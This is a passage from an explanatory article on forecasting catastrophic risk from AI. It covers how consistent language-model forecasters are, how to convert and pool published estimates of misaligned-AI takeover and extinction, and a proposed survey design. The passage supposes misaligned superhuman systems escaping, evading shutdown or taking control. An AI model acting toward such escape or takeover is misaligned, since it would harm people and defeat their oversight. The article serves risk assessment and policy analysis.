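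More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but this depended on the check. On questions from forecasting sites, models that violated the conditional rule more had worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.92). On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71 for the conditional rule and −0.36 for negation, so models that failed the negation check more badly were, if anything, more accurate. The study tested few models, and more capable models may be both more coherent and more accurate. Coherence does not ensure accuracy, since a model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check. When the researchers adjusted one model's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

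Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replaced the separate checks with a single measure, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. It covers every logical relation within a set of questions. When they asked 15 models about future stock returns, the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 between models, although their Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. In further tests of one model, irrelevant details in the question could make its answers about ten times as incoherent.

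Models contradict themselves much less when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave three models 30 sets of related questions. For almost every consistency rule tested, the models' answers in separate chats broke the rule in more than half of the sets. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4's in one set. Using a single conversation is a weaker test of consistency, because a model can use subtraction to make its last answer fit the others.

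### A check on the outcomes of deployment

Suppose a researcher asks a model, in separate chats, how likely each of six outcomes is to be the worst one reached by 2100 if someone deploys a misaligned superhuman AI by then. The second column below gives invented answers, which sum to 120%. A trader could sell the model six contracts at these prices, each paying $1 if its outcome is the worst one reached. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents.

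The last two columns show the answers adjusted to total 100%, one by subtracting the same amount from every answer and the other by dividing every answer by 1.2.

| Worst outcome reached by 2100 | Model's answer | After equal subtraction | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm, still running | 16% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Successful shutdown | 30% | 26.7% | 25% |
| Contained harm | 30% | 26.7% | 25% |
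| Recoverable catastrophe | 20% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 20% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Extinction | 4% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

Both corrections are coherent, but one makes extinction five times as likely as the other. Arithmetic shows only that something is wrong, but the model's explanations might show which answer to change. If the model had counted as successful any shutdowns that came only after a billion deaths, the researcher could ask it the question about shutdowns again. If it then answered 10% instead of 30%, the total would be 100% and extinction would stay at 4%.

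Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, automated this kind of repair by training a small language model to read the reasoning behind a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions and revise the probabilities together. On ordinary forecasting questions, this reduced inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When the small model was given the probabilities without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A purely mathematical correction removed every inconsistency and improved the score by 2.8%.

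### Accuracy on ordinary questions

AI systems now forecast many ordinary events about as well as the best people. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

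The comparison with superforecasters is uncertain because FRI last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection. FRI acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the price, but extinction has no informative market price.

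The best forecasting systems also work differently from the models in Kauk's study, which answered a single prompt from memory. Cassi's system, for example, searches for recent information, generates sub-questions and combines forecasts from several models. Simpler set-ups like Kauk's can have biases that matter greatly for rare events. The three models that Spiro tested overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Those models are now old, and the bias may be smaller for events that seem unlikely, but even a few points would be a large part of a 10% estimate.

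A question about what follows the deployment of a misaligned AI is conditional, concerns AI itself and may cover many decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with FRI staff, gives reasons to doubt language models' forecasts on all three kinds of question. About a year before the article, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Long-range accuracy is almost untested, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions skew towards the shortest horizons.

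Asking an AI forecaster to take a more worried view does not solve the problem. FRI staff told Astral Codex Ten that a system told to assume powerful AI will arrive soon raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out the implications.

FRI is studying conditional forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position, with or without changing one thing, and count how often each outcome follows. They can then compare that frequency with the conditional probability a model gives. A model that did well would show that it can reason from a condition in a world whose rules it knows, but nobody knows the corresponding rules for a misaligned superhuman AI.

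## Putting estimates on one scale and combining them

Adjusting one published estimate to match another's condition, time horizon or outcome often takes a single multiplication or division, but each adjustment adds an assumption that the original forecaster may not share.

### What each study asked

Few studies have estimated the chance of takeover itself. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites, did, and gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100. In 2024 the group gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. The table compares the questions behind these forecasts with those in the main studies described earlier.

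| Source | Event and threshold | Condition | Horizon | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of at least $5 million | None | 2050 | Shutdown, successful or not |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | None | 2050 | Contained harm or worse |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | A million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm | Business as usual, or pragmatic measures | 2025–2030 | Contained harm or worse |
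| Samotsvety, 2024 | Over a million deaths in a year | None | 10 years | Contained harm or worse |
| Carlsmith, high-impact step | Over $1 trillion of damage | His first three steps hold | 2070 | Contained harm or worse |
| FRI, 2022 tournament | Over 10% of humans die within five years | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Recoverable catastrophe or worse |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Over 10% of humans die within five years | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Recoverable catastrophe or worse |
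| Carlsmith, disempowerment step | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | His first four steps hold | 2070 | Disempowerment and extinction together |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover | No catastrophe before such AI arrives | 2100 | Disempowerment and extinction together |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None, or 100 years | Disempowerment and extinction together |
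| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | None | 2100 | Extinction and part of disempowerment |
| FRI, 2022 tournament | Population below 5,000 | None | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Extinction |
| Greenblatt | Extinction | Misaligned AI has taken over | 300 years after takeover | Extinction |

None of these forecasts is conditional on someone deploying a misaligned superhuman AI. Greenblatt's comes closest, but it assumes a takeover has already succeeded. Only one row covers shutdown, and none covers a misaligned system that keeps running without doing serious harm.

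The questions about mass death don't cover whether the survivors keep control, so they can't separate a recoverable catastrophe from a permanent one. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) does cover the aftermath of a disaster. Its 23 forecasters gave a 75% chance that the policy response would be insufficient. That is a small group, and a society could still recover after an insufficient response.

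### Changing the condition

In 2022 the FTX Foundation asked the forecasting group Samotsvety how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Eleven forecasters gave a pooled estimate of 38%. A summary of the forecasts compared this directly with the group's 25% estimate for takeover by 2100 and concluded that takeover made up about two-thirds of the risk from AI.

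Eli Lifland, who had collected the forecasts, pointed out the mistake. Unlike the 25%, the 38% assumes that the technology arrives. The group gave an 81% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive by 2100. If takeover can happen only after such AI arrives, its probability given arrival is 25%/81%, or 31%. Takeover's share of the risk is then 31%/38%, or about 82%.

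The correction matters less for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. They gave 14% for takeover, 86% for transformative AI and 23% for catastrophe given artificial general intelligence. The correction raises takeover's share of the catastrophe probability from 61% to 71%.

Even the corrected comparison is inexact, because the 81% is for arrival by 2100, the 38% is conditional on arrival by 2070, and the two questions define the technology differently. The 38% also has no end date, so it can include catastrophes after 2100, which the 25% excludes.

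The same division gives a lower limit for the probability of takeover once someone deploys a misaligned superhuman system. If such a system would also count as transformative AI, the probability of its deployment by 2100 can't exceed 81%. Dividing 25% by 81% or less gives at least about 31%. If the forecasters thought deployment was only 50% likely, the probability of takeover after deployment would be 50%.

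Converting a conditional estimate into an unconditional one takes more information, because the event might also happen when the condition isn't met. Samotsvety didn't publish a probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but gave 32% for its arrival within the next 20 years and 73% for its arrival by 2100. Multiplying these by the 38% conditional estimate gives a probability between 12% and 28% that it arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows. An unconditional estimate would also have to include catastrophes in worlds where it arrives later or never, and their probability is unknown.

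### Changing the horizon

The simplest way to compare a forecast for the next decade, such as Evan Hubinger's 10% for extinction, with forecasts for 2100 is to assume that each decade carries the same 10% risk if extinction hasn't already happened. There are 7.4 decades from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, so the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 gives 74%, which is too high because humanity faces the risk in later decades only if it survives the earlier ones.

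A constant rate suits events such as large earthquakes, whose causes change little from one decade to the next. The danger from superhuman AI depends on whether such AI exists, how well developers can align it, and what people have done about the danger. If Hubinger expected nearly all of the danger to come in a single transition during the next decade, his figure for 2100 would be only slightly above 10%. If he expected superhuman AI in the 2040s, his figure could be far above 54%.

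Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% per decade or zero. Her estimate for the first decade is 10%, and her estimate for the whole period to 2100 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^7.4), or 40%. Each decade of survival gives her more reason to believe that the risk is zero.

We can check the assumption against the medians from FRI's 2026 panel. The table converts the experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity into an implied risk per decade for each period.

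| AI progress by 2030 | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Rapid | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Under slow progress, the implied risk more than doubles and then falls. Under rapid progress, it starts high and halves after 2050. A constant rate fits the 2022 tournament much worse. Extending the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 at the same rate gives about 0.001% by 2100, but their actual median for 2100 was 0.38%, about 400 times as high. A forecast for one date is therefore a poor guide to the same person's forecast for another.

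### Changing the outcome

We can convert a forecast of takeover into one of extinction by multiplying it by the chance that takeover leads to extinction. Samotsvety gives a 25% chance of takeover by 2100, and Greenblatt gives a roughly 25% chance that takeover leads to extinction. Multiplying them gives about a 6% chance of a takeover by 2100 that leads to extinction, though the extinction could come long afterwards. The other 19% covers takeovers that leave survivors, however many people they kill.

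This calculation combines estimates from two sources that may mean different things by takeover. Greenblatt excludes cases where AI systems gain power through deals with humans and mostly honour those deals. Someone who counts such cases as takeover should probably use a lower chance of extinction.

Even when definitions match, multiplying two group averages can give a misleading result. Suppose one person gives takeover a 50% chance and extinction after takeover 80%, while another gives 5% and 10%. Their probabilities of extinction through takeover are 40% and 0.5%, which average about 20%. Multiplying the group's average answers, 27.5% and 45%, gives only about 12%. The second figure is lower because the person who thinks takeover is more likely also thinks it is more likely to lead to extinction. To avoid this error, researchers should multiply each respondent's answers before averaging.

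Converting the probability of a narrow outcome into that of a wider one requires division, which can magnify small errors. A forecaster might give 5% to existential catastrophe under FRI's numerical definition and think that only a quarter of takeovers would meet it. If nothing else could cause such a catastrophe, her implied probability of takeover is 20%. It would be 50% if she thought that one takeover in ten would meet the definition.

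### Three ways to pool forecasts

After putting several people's estimates on the same scale, a researcher may want to combine them into one number. The mean and the median are the familiar choices, but many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. An event's odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For *n* people, the researcher multiplies their odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result *o* back into a probability with *o*/(1 + *o*).

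The choice of pooling method matters for Samotsvety's 2024 forecast of the probability of a million deaths from AI in one year. Six forecasters answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The table shows the results of pooling their answers in three ways, and how each result would change if one answer were more extreme.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 17.3% | 13% | 9.7% |
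| Lowest answer is 0.01% instead of 1% | 17.2% | 13% | 4.8% |
| Highest answer is 95% instead of 40% | 26.5% | 13% | 15.8% |

If a sceptic lowers their probability a hundredfold, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by half. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, and several superforecasters in FRI's tournament gave that answer for extinction. For its 2022 forecasts, Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest answers before pooling, which limits how much one person can change the result.

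The two methods differ most when opinions are furthest apart. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. Their mean is 10%. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, and the square root of the product is 0.0173, so the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. (With only two numbers, the median is the same as the mean.)

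A mean of 10% is defensible if one group has roughly the right picture of the world and we can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues this, and adds that averaging probabilities suits decisions because the expected harm from an event is proportional to its probability. FRI's finding that the groups differ in their basic outlook fits the case where one group is roughly right fairly well. But equal weights are a strong assumption. A reader who gives the worried group an 8% chance of being right and the sceptics 92% also gets a weighted average of 1.7%.

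The geometric mean is more defensible if all the forecasters have considered one another's arguments and each knows something the others don't. A very low answer may then reflect strong evidence, which the mean would mostly ignore. In a 2014 comparison by Ville Satopää and colleagues, the geometric mean was also more accurate than the mean or the median at pooling 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. We can't infer much from that result about a sceptic's 0.12% for extinction, which might reflect strong evidence or a habit of treating unfamiliar dangers as negligible.

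The geometric mean of odds can also give the five outcomes probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three exclusive outcomes and three experts, each of whom gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Dividing each figure by the total fixes this, but then the combined probability of extinction depends on which other outcomes the researcher asked about. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities avoids this problem.

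Sometimes neither method is right. If two experts both start at 50% and separate pieces of evidence move each of them to 25%, someone with both pieces should estimate 10%. If they both started at 10% and each rose to 25%, someone with both pieces should estimate 50%. A pooled figure between the experts' answers is suitable only when their evidence largely overlaps, and forecasters rarely report how much it does.

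### Cooke's weights

A researcher can give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts answer the questions of interest as well as test questions from their field whose answers the researcher knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

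An expert's main score, for accuracy, is the chance that someone with honest and accurate ranges would miss at least as many test questions as she did. About one true value in ten should fall outside such ranges, so with ten questions the score is 7% for three misses, 1% for four and 0.2% for five. A second score is higher for narrower ranges, since a range from 5% to 10% is more useful than one from 3% to 90%. The researcher multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and ignores experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff.

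Accuracy usually affects the weights much more than information does. Suppose one expert scores 0.07 for accuracy and 2 for information, and another scores 0.002 and 3. If both pass the cutoff, their weights are proportional to the products of their scores, 0.14 and 0.006, so the first expert gets 96% of the total weight. If the first expert put the probability of some risk at 1% and the second put it at 20%, the weighted average would be 1.8%, compared with an ordinary mean of 10.5%.

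Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. That comparison used the same test questions to set and judge the weights, and the advantage shrank when the researchers used separate questions. Hanea, McBride and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that specialists still disagree about how much performance weights help.

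The greater difficulty for AI is finding test questions that show skill at predicting superhuman systems. Colson and Cooke consider expert judgment suitable for questions such as the toxicity of a new chemical in humans, which researchers could measure in principle. They consider it unsuitable where a field has no relevant expertise or measurements, as with the behaviour of a god. Superhuman AI falls somewhere between the two. We have related measurements from today's systems, but these may be of little use for predicting a system that can outthink the people measuring it.

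### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use these estimates to make policy. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can justify these numbers to a sceptic. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, or to private organisations using such forecasts.

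For asteroid impacts, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory. Forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, which varied widely in FRI's 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

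They also don't think a good track record can settle whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always reports an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is undetectable.

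This objection goes too far, because the result depends on mixing a few rare events with many common ones. In a set of 300 questions about million-to-one events, probably none of the events would happen. That outcome would favour a forecaster who said "one in a million" every time over one who said "1%" every time by about 20 to 1. The stronger part of the objection is that success with such questions might not carry over to questions about AI.

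Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. They attribute this partly to self-selection among both forecasters and AI researchers. Forecasters could also learn to err on the high side because the logarithmic score has an unlimited penalty for wrongly saying 0%, though for extinction itself the incentive is to err on the low side. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the danger.

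One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case. This principle assigns the burden of proof, but it doesn't make low estimates more reliable. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could put the burden on the companies.

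Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Numbers also let others see how a person's view changes. In her example, a cyberattack using AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. Someone who had thought this 1% likely raises their estimate of existential risk from one in a million to one in a thousand, while someone who had thought it 80% likely raises theirs from 10% to 10.2%.

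The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of her estimate moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times her starting estimate. This supports Hickman's argument in a way, because nobody could have found the contradiction if she had said only that the risk was tiny and would become more serious. It also shows that people can give precise numbers without much thought.

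Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) argues that the essay misunderstands the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which probabilities express degrees of belief. But the essay accepts that people can have such beliefs and questions only whether a government can act on them.

Another reader objected that policymakers need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which they can't work out from an overall probability, even an accurate one. For example, we could put the risk from a large asteroid near zero because we expect to deflect it, but that estimate wouldn't justify cancelling the deflection programme. For AI, it is hard even to define the risk without countermeasures, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

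### Using a range

Governments can often act without settling on one probability. Suppose a monitoring rule would cost $10 billion, a long pause in AI development would cost $20 trillion, and each would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million and ignore future generations, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above about 0.001%, and the pause when it is above 2.5%. The rule is therefore worth its cost at both the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%. The pause is worth its cost at the worried group's estimate but not at the sceptics', and at the mean of 10% but not at the 1.7% given by the geometric mean of the odds.

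Reporting a range instead of a pooled number therefore shows which decisions depend on the disagreement. The calculation still needs an estimate of each measure's effect. If a pause increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do, it would not be worth any sacrifice.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues for publishing a whole distribution. His best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he thinks a single average misleads when the uncertainty in each step covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the discussion of the paper, he defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for simple means. The choice of mean matters for policy because even a small chance that the world is very dangerous can make the average risk much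 higher than the typical risk.

Ranges can also make estimates seem more reliable than they are. A range from the lowest to the highest published figure depends on whom journalists happened to ask, and a model's range reflects only the uncertainties its builder thought of. A useful range should come with the assumption that produces each end.

### A model set of questions

The questions below combine features of the studies above and are meant to avoid those studies' faults. They do not come from any existing survey. "Such a system" means a misaligned superhuman AI, as defined at the start.

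| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that someone deploys such a system by the end of 2050, including inside a company or by letting it escape? | Readers can convert between conditional and unconditional figures. |
| Assume that this happens and that no unrelated catastrophe follows. How likely are such systems to do over $1 billion of damage, kill over 1,000 people or take control within 20 years of the first deployment? | The clock starts at deployment, so a late deployment leaves as much time for harm as an early one. The question also covers later systems, in case the first is harmless. |
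| If they do none of these things, how likely is it that people have switched off or withdrawn all of them? | This separates successful shutdown from systems that are still running and might be waiting. |
| If they do, divide 100% among the worst results within the 20 years: up to 10% of humanity dies and people keep control; over 10% die and people keep control; some people survive but lose control; nobody survives. | The options don't overlap and leave no gaps. Deaths and loss of control don't stand in for each other. |
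| If people keep control after over 10% die, how likely are they to rebuild? If they lose control, how likely are they never to regain it? | Observers could count deaths or test control after 20 years, but recovery and permanence need a separate judgment. |
| If a developer or government orders a current AI system off, how likely is every copy to stop within 30 days? | Some answers will resolve soon, so researchers can score them and use them as test questions. |
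| What is the lowest and highest probability you find reasonable for each outcome, and what assumption leads to each? | Readers can judge the reasons and see which policies depend on them. |

Each severity level needs to start exactly where the one below it ends. In the notes to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, losses of $100 million to $10 billion are "severe" and losses above $100 billion are "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

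Researchers should ask for each person's own probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how FRI's panel question about other people's votes misled readers. Because splitting an event into parts can raise its estimated probability, half of the respondents, chosen at random, should see all six outcomes in one list instead of answering in stages. Researchers should also publish every respondent's answers with the names removed, so that others can pool them differently. The headline table should use the mean, because the means for the six outcomes will sum to 100%, but the median should appear beside it to show whether a few people's high estimates account for most of the mean probability of a bad outcome.

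Before accepting a respondent's answers, the survey should show her what they imply. If she gives a 10% chance that misaligned superhuman AI is deployed, a 65% chance of serious harm or loss of control if it is, and a 15% chance of extinction in those cases, her chance of extinction is about 10% given deployment and 1% overall.
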